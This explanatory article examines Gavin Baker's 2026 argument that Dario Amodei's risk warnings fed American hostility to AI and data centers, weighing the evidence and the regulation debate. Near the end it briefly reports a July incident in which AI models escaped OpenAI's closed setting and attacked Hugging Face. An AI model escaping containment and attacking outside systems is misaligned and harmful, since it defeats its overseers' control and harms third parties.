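# Gavin Baker's claim that Dario Amodei's AI warnings fueled the American backlash

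## Who are Gavin Baker and Dario Amodei, and what did they disagree about?

In August 2026 the American investor Gavin Baker argued that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had lost the debate over how governments should regulate artificial intelligence and had hurt the industry. Amodei had warned for years that AI could eliminate jobs on a large scale, help people do serious harm or escape human control. Baker said these warnings had mainly made Americans hostile to AI, and that this hostility was adding to local opposition to data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. He urged Amodei to speak about AI more positively. Amodei agreed that the public viewed AI negatively, but said warnings like his were not the main cause.

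Baker made his case in a post on X and on the *All-In* podcast, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Says He's Not an AI Pessimist*. Four Silicon Valley investors and entrepreneurs host *All-In*, including David Sacks, who had earlier been President Trump's AI adviser. The August 14 episode first drew attention for a different remark. Baker said he had heard secondhand that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world, according to 瓦砾村夫 (2026) in *达里奥称Anthropic可能成为全球唯一公司，马斯克回应*. Anthropic flatly denied it. Baker then turned to public opinion and said he feared for AI companies' business and for American leadership in AI, as Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*.

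Amodei, who rarely posts on X, answered there at length the next day. He agreed with Baker that the public has a negative view of AI and called it "a big problem" (quoted in Willison, 2026), but he disagreed about the cause and the remedy. Amodei traced the hostility to a decades-old distrust of companies, governments and the technology industry that now extends to AI. He doubted that any advertising campaign could undo that distrust. He argued that people would come round when AI companies delivered results such as actual cures for disease, and that until then the companies should be honest about the risks. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, noted that he also denied that his message was mostly negative.

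They also differed over regulation. Amodei thought that whether regulation entrenches or restrains the biggest companies depends on what the rules contain. He wrote that people in Silicon Valley tend to assume that any regulation ends up entrenching these companies and that people elsewhere tend to assume it restrains them, and he thought both views too simple.

### The two men and their interests

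Baker is managing partner and chief investment officer of Atreides Management, an investment firm he founded in 2019 after working at the fund company Fidelity. Atreides reported about $14 billion in assets at the end of September 2026, according to Insider Monkey's *Gavin Baker Stock Portfolio*. His best-known investment is SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. He took part in a SpaceX funding round in 2015 while at Fidelity and later bought more shares through Atreides, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in *Who Benefited from the SpaceX IPO?* (Yoo, 2026).

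That investment is relevant to the dispute because SpaceX is now an AI company too. It makes Grok, a family of models that competes with Anthropic's Claude, and Fortune (2026) described Musk as betting the company's future overwhelmingly on AI. SpaceX went public on June 12, 2026, two months before the podcast. Its shares rose 19% that day, which left the company worth $2.2 trillion, about a hundred times its value in 2017. In August, Webull carried a review of SpaceX's disclosed shareholders that described the Atreides stake as the most concentrated bet among them.

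Baker disclosed part of this on the podcast, saying that he held no Anthropic shares and generally does not invest in Musk's competitors. "Generally" leaves room for exceptions such as Meta, which trains its own models and was among the fund's three largest stock holdings in the third quarter of 2026, according to HoldingsIntel's *Atreides Management, LP*. The other two were SpaceX, the largest, and Astera Labs, whose chips move data between processors inside data centers. Atreides also held about $250 million of stock in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, in the second quarter, according to HoldingsIntel.

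As a large shareholder in SpaceX, Baker gains if the public or the government thinks worse of Anthropic, which gives him a motive to accuse Amodei. But he also invests in chips and data centers and loses money when towns refuse to let anyone build, whoever is to blame, so he has a practical reason to find the true cause of the opposition.

Amodei worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, before he co-founded Anthropic in 2021. The company presents itself as unusually concerned with safety, and it also builds some of the most capable models in the world. By August 2026 its revenue was running at $65 billion a year, more than seven times the pace at the end of 2025, according to figures Kahn took from Bloomberg. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, and it went public on November 19 at a value of $1.5 trillion. Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the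 biggest IPO* (2026) called the offering the biggest on record. It raised $81.3 billion, compared with $75 billion for SpaceX in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

So Amodei wrote his reply about three months before asking the public for money. A chief executive in that position could hardly say that his speeches had turned the country against his product. His critics also see a commercial motive in the warnings, since a company that calls its technology dangerous advertises how powerful it is and may win rules that its rivals struggle to meet. But the warnings also have a commercial cost, and some of Anthropic's investors had complained about it.

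Sacks had a different kind of stake. He had advised the administration on AI policy, and for almost a year before Baker came on the show, he had been accusing Anthropic of manipulating that policy.

These interests matter more for some claims than for others. Baker's story about the "only private company" rests on people he did not name, and Anthropic's denial rests on the word of its staff. Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?* names one of those staff members, Sholto Douglas, and Sacks later pointed out that Amodei himself had not addressed the story directly. Outsiders can check little of this, so the speakers' interests are a good reason for caution. Those interests matter less for the claim that warnings turned Americans against AI, and for Amodei's rival explanation. If either is true, there should be evidence for it in polls, in experiments and in the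 reasons residents give for opposing a building, and that evidence does not depend on who owns SpaceX stock.

### The terms of the argument

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Claude is a closed frontier model, which means customers send their requests to computers that Anthropic controls and never receive the model itself. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers produced by training that determine how the model responds. Anyone with enough computing power can then run and alter the model.

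Many people in the industry favor publishing a model's weights because it spreads control of the technology more widely. But the developer then cannot withdraw the model or stop users from removing its safeguards. Amodei said he wanted rules that allow open-weight models while addressing their particular risks. He doubted that publishing weights spreads power much, because running a large model takes many chips, so power moves to whoever owns the most chips. His critics reply that open-weight models compete with the product he sells.

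Regulatory capture means that rules come to serve the large companies they were supposed to restrain, often by burdening smaller rivals. Suppose the law required a $10 million safety test for every new model. The test would cost a company with $65 billion in yearly revenue less than two hundredths of one percent of that revenue, but it would cost a start-up with $20 million in revenue half of everything it takes in. A large company could therefore welcome the rule, and even campaign for it by playing up the danger, which is what Sacks accuses Anthropic of doing. Amodei answers that Anthropic tries to back rules that slow the leading companies and favor smaller ones. He said many of the rules it has supported exempt companies whose revenue or training spending is below a certain level, or apply only to the most advanced models.

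Kahn, who edits AI coverage at *Fortune*, sided with Amodei on this point. He observed that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants despite many safety rules, which probably burden big chains less. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it is less useful for frontier AI, where the cost of computing already limits the number of competitors before any regulation.

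Preemption occurs when a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. It matters here because states acted first. California passed a law on frontier AI in 2025, when there was little comparable federal law. Companies that favor preemption want one national set of rules instead of up to fifty. Opponents object that if Congress overrides the states without passing serious rules of its own, developers will face almost no regulation.

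Data centers connect this policy argument to ordinary towns. To train a frontier model, a developer runs huge amounts of data through many thousands of chips, often for months. Answering users' questions then takes more computing. Models have also tended to improve as developers put more resources into building them, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. A company that wants a better model or more customers therefore needs more chips, buildings to house them, and a great deal of electricity.

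Data centers need permits, so public opposition can hinder the industry far more than individuals can by declining to use chatbots. A county board that dislikes AI can refuse a permit or declare a moratorium, a temporary ban on construction. If Baker is right that risk warnings led people to oppose data centers, then Amodei's warnings have slowed the construction that Anthropic depends on.

### The backlash

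"Backlash" here means the growth of negative American opinion about AI during 2025 and 2026, and the political and local action against AI. In April, Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) cited a Pew survey in which 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the spread of AI. In the same period, residents in many parts of the country organized against data centers, and candidates for office took up the subject.

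### Who made the accusation before Baker

Others had blamed Amodei before Baker did, though in 2025 the criticism was mostly about his motives. That May, Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. In June, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and described him as believing that AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called this an "outrageous lie", as Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*. A year later, Baker passed on a similar story of Anthropic as the last private company. Huang had his own interests in the dispute, because Nvidia sells chips to nearly every AI developer and Amodei had called for tighter limits on selling them to China.

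Sacks sharpened the charge in October 2025, while still advising Trump, after Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of what AI was becoming. Sacks responded on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and he held the company chiefly responsible for a rush of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. He did not yet argue that Amodei had soured the general public on AI.

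That argument appeared in industry commentary in January 2026. Huang said on the technology podcast *No Priors* that respected people had done a lot of damage by spreading a "doomer" story about AI, and that so much pessimism was scaring people away from investing in the technology. The complaint had shifted from the speakers' motives to the effects of their words. It no longer depended on proving that anyone was insincere, because even an honest warning can frighten people.

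In April Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made both complaints. Anthropic had just unveiled a model so powerful that it gave access to only a few partners, and Amodei had repeated his concern about a "serious employment crisis". Axios reported that Altman called this "fear-based marketing" and said the doomerism had not helped. OpenAI is Anthropic's most direct rival, and by August both companies were heading for a share sale. According to Ma, both chief executives had also softened their statements about jobs by then, and Amodei was describing AI as something that multiplies what workers produce.

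Some of the pressure came from inside Anthropic, according to a profile of Amodei by the technology news outlet The Information, available in Chinese as 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026). At a closed meeting with investors and advisers earlier in the year, a board member proposed an image campaign like those Microsoft and Facebook had once run, built around hopeful uses of AI such as drug discovery. Amodei refused on the spot. He said that people used to do it that way, but that this time the question was closer to one of human survival. During the soccer World Cup, Anthropic instead ran a television advertisement that opened with bleak images, including a row of gravestones. The profile also listed the heads of Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta as recent critics of Amodei, some of them indirectly. They complained that he had gathered too much power, spoke too gloomily about risk or exaggerated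 the dangers of open models.

The refusal is some evidence that Amodei's warnings are not only marketing, since he turned down more conventional marketing when a member of his own board asked for it. It doesn't show how the public heard him. When Baker urged a more positive message on August 14, Amodei had already considered and rejected that advice.

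## What did Baker say, and how does his argument work?

Baker made two complaints about Amodei. On the podcast, he passed on a story about Anthropic's ambitions. On X, after Anthropic's staff denied that story, he criticized both the way Amodei talks about AI and the effects of that talk. Several news reports treated the two as one, but Baker tried to explain the backlash only in his complaint on X.

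### The order of events

Baker and the hosts of *All-In* recorded the episode on Thursday, August 13, 2026, and the show published it the next day. *All-In* posted a clip of Baker's remark on X just before 5 p.m. Eastern time on Friday. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic denied it shortly after 11 that night. Baker replied to Douglas at about 9 on Saturday morning, and Amodei answered Baker at about 6:45 that evening. These times come from the posts' identification numbers, which encode when each was posted. The numbers appear in links in the episode notes of This Week In AI, another podcast from *All-In* co-host Jason Calacanis.

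So Baker published his criticism of Amodei's public warnings on August 15, while he was backing away from something else he had said.

### The remark about "the only private company"

Benzinga quoted Baker as saying on the podcast that "multiple people I trust" had told him Amodei said "Anthropic might be the only private company in the world at some point". According to Kahn, Baker took the remark as a sign of a "maximalist" vision in which only Anthropic and the US government would decide who could use the most powerful AI. Sacks called the idea "hubristic" and repeated his charge of regulatory capture.

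Douglas called the story "completely false", and Sasha de Marigny, Anthropic's chief brand and communications officer, called it "complete and utter nonsense". Neither could prove it, since nobody can account for every conversation Amodei has had. But Baker's evidence was weak too. If the people repeating the story all heard it from the same person, there is at most one witness. Baker himself wrote afterwards that people had heard "some variation of this", which sounds more like a rumor than like several accounts of one meeting. The story also changed in the notes for *This Week In AI*, where a remark Amodei had supposedly made became something that Anthropic's leadership "privately believes".

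Amodei did not address the quotation, but he rejected the idea behind it. According to Kahn, he said that the cost of computing tends to concentrate economic power in AI, and that this is very different from saying only one or a few companies will exist. The rumor could have started when someone heard the first claim and repeated it as the second, though nobody has shown that this happened.

Baker thanked Douglas "for setting the record straight", but said the larger issue was that "multiple very serious people in Silicon Valley" believed the story because it was "consistent with Dario's public messaging". His claim was now about Amodei's reputation rather than what Amodei had said. Amodei may have that reputation, but it is weak evidence about his messaging. Huang had described him in similar terms more than a year earlier, and Sacks had been accusing Anthropic of scheming since October,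 so investors who found the story plausible could have been judging Amodei by his own speeches or by what his opponents said about him.

Whether or not Amodei made the remark, it can't explain the backlash. If he made it, he did so in private, and residents had been organizing against data centers for many months by the time Baker repeated it on a popular show. The remark is also a prediction of enormous success for Anthropic rather than a risk warning, and it probably frightens people more when a critic repeats it. Calacanis drew a frightening conclusion from it, arguing that if an AI company really believes it will be the only company in the world, it is studying its customers' data and planning to take their business.

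### What Baker blamed on the podcast

In the first half of the episode, Baker blamed opposition to data centers on media coverage, a book's error about water use, and a Chinese campaign. He did not blame Amodei in that discussion. This explanation is quite different from the one that made headlines two days later. Whether he had his facts right about water and electricity is a separate question.

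News outlets differed on where Baker complained about Amodei's warnings. PYMNTS, relying on a TechCrunch report, said he did so both on the podcast and in the post. Kahn reported the complaint right after the podcast remarks without saying where Baker had made it. Benzinga placed it in the exchange on X, which is where the sentences outlets quoted for the complaint come from.

The two accounts can both be true, because opposition to data centers can have several causes. But the more of the opposition one account explains, the less is left for the other. If a resident votes against a data center because of a false figure about water, then Amodei's speeches did not produce that vote, and more cheerful speeches would not change it. Media coverage is harder to separate from Amodei's influence, because most people who hear his warnings hear them through the news. Some of the coverage that Baker,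 on the podcast, blamed for the backlash may therefore be coverage of Amodei.

### What Baker wrote on X

After thanking Douglas, Baker argued that leaving powerful AI with a few companies and governments could be riskier than distributing it widely. He cited Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who had recently published a 6,000-word manifesto on AI. Baker then wrote that Amodei had "lost the argument" over regulation. In his reply, Amodei quoted a phrase to the same effect, that events had "failed to result in" the regulatory path he preferred.

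According to Benzinga's summary, Baker wrote that the push for stricter regulation had not achieved its purpose and could instead fuel opposition to building data centers. He said Amodei was about to be running one of the most important companies in the world and "respectfully" suggested that he try to be "a more positive advocate for his own industry". He wanted Amodei to say more about the benefits of AI, including advances in medicine, and to stay open to regulation if it turned out to be needed.

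Baker's post was milder than much of the argument that followed. He did not tell Amodei to stop mentioning risks, and he did not rule out regulation. Amodei seems to have read it that way too, since he began his answer by thanking Baker for "an especially thoughtful exchange".

The reports differ on how strongly Baker linked Amodei's warnings to the backlash. According to Benzinga, he said Amodei's approach *could* fuel opposition to data centers. According to PYMNTS, he said the warnings "have helped drive a backlash" already. In Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026), the criticism is that Amodei's talk of centralized power and mass job loss "has stoked the growing backlash". None of them says Baker called the warnings the main cause.

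### The argument step by step

In the passages that outlets quoted, Baker states his conclusions and leaves out most of what connects them. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Amodei's warnings reach ordinary Americans.
2. Americans who hear the warnings come to think worse of AI.
3. Americans who think worse of AI oppose data centers near their homes, which holds the industry back.
4. The warnings have not won the regulation that Amodei wanted.
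5. A more positive message would therefore be better for the industry and for the country.

If the warnings reach the public, polls should find that many Americans have heard that AI might eliminate jobs or escape human control, and that people in the industry say so. Americans do not need to know Amodei's name, because someone can read a headline about half of entry-level office jobs disappearing and not notice who made the prediction. So a poll in which few people recognize Amodei would not refute Baker. His case would suffer much more if most people who worry about AI traced the worry to something else, such as their own workplace or a bad experience with a chatbot.

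Social media alone probably doesn't carry the warnings very far. Amodei's answer to Baker had 7 million views on X when one website copied it. Even if each view had come from a different American adult, that would be less than 3% of American adults, and this post was unusually prominent. Most of the warnings' reach would have to come from television and news sites, which choose what to pass on. Ma reported Amodei's complaint that clips on social media often make his statements sound gloomier than they are, because gloom gets clicks. If he is right, his warnings do reach people, but in a distorted form. That would make Baker's remedy harder to carry out, because Amodei could add a lot of optimism to his speeches without changing the clips.

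One step in Baker's argument is that warnings make people think worse of AI. The best test of this is a survey experiment, in which researchers show a warning to one randomly chosen group and a neutral text to another, then ask both the same questions. If Baker is right, the group that read the warning should be more hostile to AI. It would count against this step if the two groups answered alike, or if the warning only made people want safety rules without making them dislike the technology. Random assignment is important because people who already distrust AI may seek out frightening news about it. A simple comparison would then find that people who hear more warnings are more hostile, even if the warnings had no effect.

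An experiment like this usually measures the effect of one message a few minutes later, but Baker is talking about warnings that people have heard for years. Polls over that longer period should, if he is right, show opinion getting worse faster after prominent warnings, such as Amodei's prediction about jobs in May 2025. If Americans had already soured on AI by then, or if they soured at the same rate afterwards, Baker's case would be weaker. But a drop after a warning would not prove him right, because the models were improving and spreading through workplaces during the same months.

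According to Ma, Amodei made a competing prediction that companies lose no public trust, and may even gain some, by being honest about risks instead of ignoring them. The same experiments can test this if researchers also ask people how much they trust the company that issued the warning. Both men could be partly right, since a warning could make people more afraid of AI and also more trusting of Anthropic.

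Baker himself warned about concentrated power in the same post that criticized Amodei, and Semafor counted that danger among the warnings that critics blamed for the backlash. If such warnings turn people against AI, they should do so whether they come from Amodei, Zuckerberg or Baker.

**Local opposition.** Disliking AI takes no effort, but fighting a data center's building permit takes evenings and sometimes money. If general hostility to AI drives these fights, opponents should often bring up AI itself, such as lost jobs or machines that nobody controls. Resistance should also be stronger where people worry more about AI, even when the projects are similar. And residents should object less to a warehouse or factory that makes the same noise and uses as much power. This step of the argument would fail if people who like AI opposed a data center next door just as often as people who fear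 it.

Residents' statements to officials are useful evidence, but they may understate hostility to AI. A zoning board can usually consider noise, traffic, water and land use, but it can't easily reject a building because an AI model might one day escape human control. A resident who is frightened of AI therefore has good reason to talk about noise instead. Anonymous surveys are a better guide to residents' views than transcripts of public hearings.

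When residents block a project, the industry loses less than it may seem to, because the developer can apply in the next county. If that county approves, the country gets the same computing power, somewhat later and probably at a higher price. Kahn reported that Baker feared for American leadership in AI. That fear would come true only if refusals reduced or seriously delayed the total computing power the United States builds while other countries kept building.

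Baker also worried that negative opinion was making business difficult for AI companies. Anthropic's revenue was growing rapidly, however, so negative opinion had not stopped customers from buying. Kahn attributed part of that growth to demand for coding tools. A software company that buys them has little reason to care whether AI is popular. Any serious harm to the industry would have to come through permits, elections and laws.

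**Regulation.** Baker's claim that the warnings won no regulation doesn't explain why Americans dislike AI. He needs it to argue that Amodei provoked hostility for nothing, since good safety rules might have made the hostility worthwhile. The claim would be false if governments had adopted, or were about to adopt, the kind of rules Amodei had asked for. Amodei answered that they were, and pointed to the safety testing that the Trump administration was reportedly planning.

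This claim is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. Politicians usually become more willing to regulate an industry when voters turn against it. If Amodei's warnings turned voters against AI, they should have made regulation more likely over time, and Baker has to explain why they didn't. He could answer that public anger led to the wrong kind of regulation. A county moratorium on data centers, for example, doesn't test frontier models for dangerous abilities. In that case, Amodei would have helped bring about rules that he never asked for and that hurt his own company. But public anger might also take longer to influence Congress than a county board, in which case August 2026 was too early to say that Amodei had lost.

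Baker's remedy doesn't follow from the other steps, even if they are all true, because optimism may not repair the damage that warnings do. For it to work, hearing an AI executive talk about new medicines would have to give people a lastingly better opinion of AI. Amodei expects the reverse. In a passage that Willison reproduced, he wrote that saying AI will cure cancer is by now "more a cliche than it is inspiring", and that most people think it deceptive. A survey experiment can test who is right here as well, provided that the message comes from the head of an AI company, since the same words might be more persuasive from a doctor than from someone selling the product.

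A positive message could help the AI industry without helping the country. Even if optimistic speeches made Americans like AI more, the country would be worse off if people then failed to prepare for a danger that turned out to be real. Whether such a message would help the country depends on how likely the dangers are and whether warnings help people avoid them, and opinion polls cannot settle either question. Baker reduced this problem by asking only for more emphasis on benefits. But airtime is limited, and the clips that Amodei complained about last only a few seconds, so more emphasis on benefits probably means less on dangers.

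### A cause or the main cause

According to PYMNTS, Baker said that the warnings *helped* drive the backlash. Amodei wrote that he didn't think the negative view of AI was "primarily caused by me or any other AI leader" warning about risks, and he put most of the blame on long-standing distrust. The two statements are compatible, because Amodei did not say that warnings have no effect on public opinion.

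To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the share of Americans with a negative view of AI rose by 20 percentage points in two years, and would have risen by 16 if no AI leader had ever issued a warning. The warnings would then account for 4 of the 20 points, so Baker would be right that they helped drive the backlash, and Amodei would be right that they were not the primary cause. Suppose also that the warnings had no other effect, so that no law passed because of them and no company became more careful. Hostility would then be the main effect of the warnings, even though they caused only a fifth of it. It is easy to mistake evidence that hostility was the warnings' main effect for evidence that the warnings were its main cause, or the reverse.

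The 4 points are the combined share of all AI leaders. Altman, Musk and many researchers have also warned about AI, so Amodei's share would be smaller, perhaps 1 or 2 points. He can withdraw only his own warnings, and people will not forget the ones they have already heard. The benefit Baker could expect from his advice is therefore smaller than the harm he attributes to the warnings.

It may also be impossible to separate the causes in this way. A warning might mainly alarm people who already distrust technology companies, because it confirms what they suspected. The hostility would then require both the distrust and the warning, so it would make little sense to ask which was the main cause. Baker could fairly reply that Amodei can change what he says much faster than anyone can repair decades of distrust.

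A small effect can still decide a local dispute. If a county board splits four to three over a data center, anything that changed one member's vote decided the result. Baker's worry about data centers could therefore be partly right even if warnings explain little of what Americans think about AI. To show that warnings had this effect, he would need evidence from the places where boards refused permits, especially where the vote was close.

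## Had Amodei lost the argument over AI regulation?

Baker was right that by August 2026 Congress had passed no law of the kind Amodei wanted, but wrong to treat the argument as over. Several states had passed laws, the White House was planning to test new models, and Amodei's main rivals had endorsed regulation in writing. Baker and Sacks also thought Amodei deserved to lose, because they believed his rules would concentrate too much power.

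### Who should hold powerful AI

After Amodei's post, Sacks wrote that Amodei believes frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while his own side believes it is "too powerful to centralize", according to Kahn. So both sides accept that the technology is dangerous but disagree about whom to fear. Sacks and Baker worry most about a few companies and officials controlling something that everyone else needs. Amodei says he shares that worry, but he also fears the rare user who wants to build a biological weapon.

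Wide distribution is safer when defenders can use a model as effectively as attackers can. In computer security they often can, because a model that finds holes in a program for a criminal can also find them for the program's owner, who can repair them. Defense is harder in biology, where one person might release a disease in a day but a vaccine would take months even if every laboratory had the same model. A person could therefore reasonably favor open release of a model that is good at hacking but oppose it for one that is good at designing biological viruses.

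The industry had argued about this in public a few weeks earlier. Willison (2026) recounts in *Open letters about AI development* that 235 companies, including Nvidia and Amazon, published a letter on July 24 supporting open-weight models. They argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that outsiders who can examine a model will find weaknesses its developer missed. OpenAI signed later, but Anthropic never did. In a statement three days after the letter, Anthropic warned about cyberattacks and biological attacks but said it had never called for a ban on open-weight models.

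Amodei told Baker that concentrating AI through regulation or distributing it widely was "a false choice". He compared regulation to the courts, which can seem stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people much better than mob justice does. A judge has great power but has to apply published rules and give reasons. The comparison only helps Amodei if an AI regulator had to do the same. An official who can block a model in secret, for any reason, has the kind of power that Baker objects to.

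The White House used something close to that power in June. It issued a directive that forced Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 model, then asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Kahn described the Fable 5 order as a temporary restriction on foreign access and said it helped prompt the British government to study the consequences of losing access to American models. Sacks publicly objected to the restrictions, although they came from the administration he had recently advised.

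The episode supports Amodei's point about fair procedures more than it supports the case against regulation. Sacks could cite it as proof that officials will abuse any control over releases, but the White House did this without the kind of agency he was warning about, so refusing to create one would not have prevented it. A law that specified when the government may stop a model, and let the company appeal, might have prevented it.

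Amodei also argued that AI concentrates power because it is expensive to build, whatever the rules are. Kahn repeated a quip by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, that a San Francisco sandwich shop has to comply with more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. Kahn thought this had become less true after California's 2025 law but still held at the federal level. Only a handful of companies could build frontier models even before that law, which supports Amodei's argument. Regulation can't be what kept everyone else out, though it could still make the concentration worse.

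### A "DMV for AI"

Sacks's practical objection was that models would wait in long queues for approval, which would handicap the United States against China, since China would not adopt the same constraints. He said Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans wait in line for a driver's license.

In June, Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, had explained in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* why delay is so expensive. A developer earns back much of the cost of training a frontier model in the few months after release. Then competitors catch up and profit margins shrink, so each week of waiting uses up some of the most valuable time. A two-month queue, for example, would use up a third of a six-month lead.

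But that calculation assumes that competitors don't have to wait as well. If every American developer spends two months in the queue, the company's model goes on sale two months late, but so does the rival model that overtakes it, so the company still gets its six months in the lead. It has to carry its costs for longer, and the public gets the benefits later. The lead shrinks only against developers who skip the queue, such as Chinese companies, or American open-weight developers if the government exempts them. Sacks's argument is therefore fairly strong about China and much weaker about competition among American companies.

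Kahn answered that some of China's AI laws, on labeling data and identifying AI-generated content, are already stricter than America's. This reply is weak, because a labeling rule doesn't delay a release. His better argument was that the United States regulated the manufacture and transport of nuclear material fairly strictly during the Cold War and still won it.

He also took up the DMV, writing that most people support licensing drivers and inspecting cars, and that regulation is not the main reason a few big companies dominate carmaking. But neither his car example nor his restaurant example answers the complaint about queues. American carmakers certify for themselves that a new model meets federal safety standards, without waiting for government approval. New drugs are closer to what Sacks fears, because a company must get approval before it can sell them, and people have complained for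 decades about how long that takes.

How closely Amodei's proposals resembled a DMV depends on whether companies would have to wait for a model to pass a government test before releasing it, or the government would only test the model and publish the result. Anthropic's policy framework, published that June, included the authority to block risky models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. So Sacks exaggerated, but his comparison had some basis.

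### Do exemptions answer the charge of capture?

Amodei's main defense against the charge of regulatory capture was that the rules Anthropic supports exempt small companies. He said SB 53, the frontier AI law that California passed in 2025, completely exempts companies below $500 million. He also said Anthropic objected to the lower threshold in an earlier California bill, SB 1047.

The law is slightly less generous to smaller companies than he made it sound. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, but a smaller company that trains a model with enough computing power still has to report, for instance, serious safety incidents. The threshold still makes a large difference. A start-up that would have lost half its revenue to a $10 million safety test doesn't have to pay for one, and the company hit hardest, just over the threshold, pays about 2%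 of its revenue. That would be annoying but would be unlikely to drive it out of business.

The exemption for small companies protects a challenger less well if the rule depends on what a model can do. Amodei said he wanted the government to test open-weight models once they get close to the frontier. A company with little revenue could still build such a model, and it would then face the test at about the time it became a threat to Anthropic. There is a safety reason to test it, since a dangerous model is dangerous whoever makes it. But Amodei can't promise both that small companies will be exempt and that all the most capable models will be tested.

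He made a similar claim about slowing AI down. Anthropic's preferred approach, he wrote, would slow the very best models without constraining companies that are catching up, which "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs". It would let challengers close the gap, but any that caught up with Anthropic would then face the same limit and could find it hard to overtake. That would be a fairly good result for Anthropic if it already had the customers.

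Sacks's version of the charge is that Anthropic wants rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. The exemptions are reasonably good evidence against this, and so is the size of Google, OpenAI and Meta, which can all afford to comply. But there could still be a milder kind of capture, in which big companies get rules that require little beyond what they already do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the most demanding ones had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law.

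### The record in August 2026

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Amodei described Anthropic as "ambivalent" about the bill, so the veto was not much of a defeat for him. SB 53, which Anthropic supported, passed a year later and requires less. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but they don't need permission to release a model.

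Amodei also spent much of 2025 and 2026 trying to stop Congress from overriding state AI laws. In 2025 congressional Republicans proposed a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation. In a newspaper essay quoted in the news report *In 10 years, all bets are off*, Amodei sympathized with the worry about a patchwork of state rules but called a freeze of this length "far too blunt an instrument". He proposed a federal transparency standard instead. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze, but Congress did not pass the transparency standard.

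Trump then acted without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that further weakened state safeguards, according to Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026), but states kept legislating. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a compromise draft bill that would set federal rules for model safety and override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Days later Anthropic asked Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law requiring independent safety tests, according to Rozen's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026).

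The biggest change was in the White House. The administration had spent months dismissing national security worries about AI and mostly dealt with the subject by trying to preempt state safety laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) dated the shift to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to give the government early access to their models. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until the previous year, would review them.

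Washington had moved toward Amodei's position, but if Bullock is right, officials changed their minds more because of the worrying model Anthropic built than because of Amodei's speeches. Part of Baker's complaint would then still hold, since Amodei's warnings to the public may have contributed little to the shift.

Industry opinion had also moved. By mid-July, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had joined Amodei in publishing detailed proposals for regulating frontier AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called the three sets of proposals "remarkably similar". Hassabis suggested a body like FINRA, the industry-funded regulator that supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight. Altman praised the idea, and Amodei told Baker he supported it too.

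Two weeks after that, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the speed of automated AI research, in which AI builds better AI, but they did not yet ask for a slowdown.

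Amodei denied in August that events had gone against him, but his best evidence was a plan the administration had not yet announced. He wrote that the administration was reportedly going to test frontier models before deployment, and open-weight models as they got closer to the frontier. He said he was "very supportive", though he would have to see the details. However, Benzinga noted a report from earlier that month that the White House had told major AI companies it would exempt open-weight models.

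That exemption, if the plan includes it, would remove a large part of what Amodei counted as a success. Testing before release matters most for open models, because a developer can't recall published weights. The plan would also hurt Anthropic's business, because Claude would go through tests that its open-weight competitors could skip.

By mid-August, Amodei had helped defeat one attempt at preemption and some modest state laws were in place, but there was no binding federal rule, which by his own account he needed. He had argued in his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency rules like California's were no longer enough. Baker's claim that Amodei had lost holds up if winning means getting a federal law. But it was out of date as a description of the argument, because Amodei pointed out that six months earlier most of the industry had still wanted to preempt every state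 rule and put nothing in its place.

### Promises and orders since August

The next month, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly. He wrote that AI was speeding up its own development, and he pointed to an incident in July when models escaped the closed setting where OpenAI was running them and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. He promised that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to that of employees. He wanted governments to require the same of Anthropic's competitors, and companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace. Some such agreements would be legally difficult without government support.

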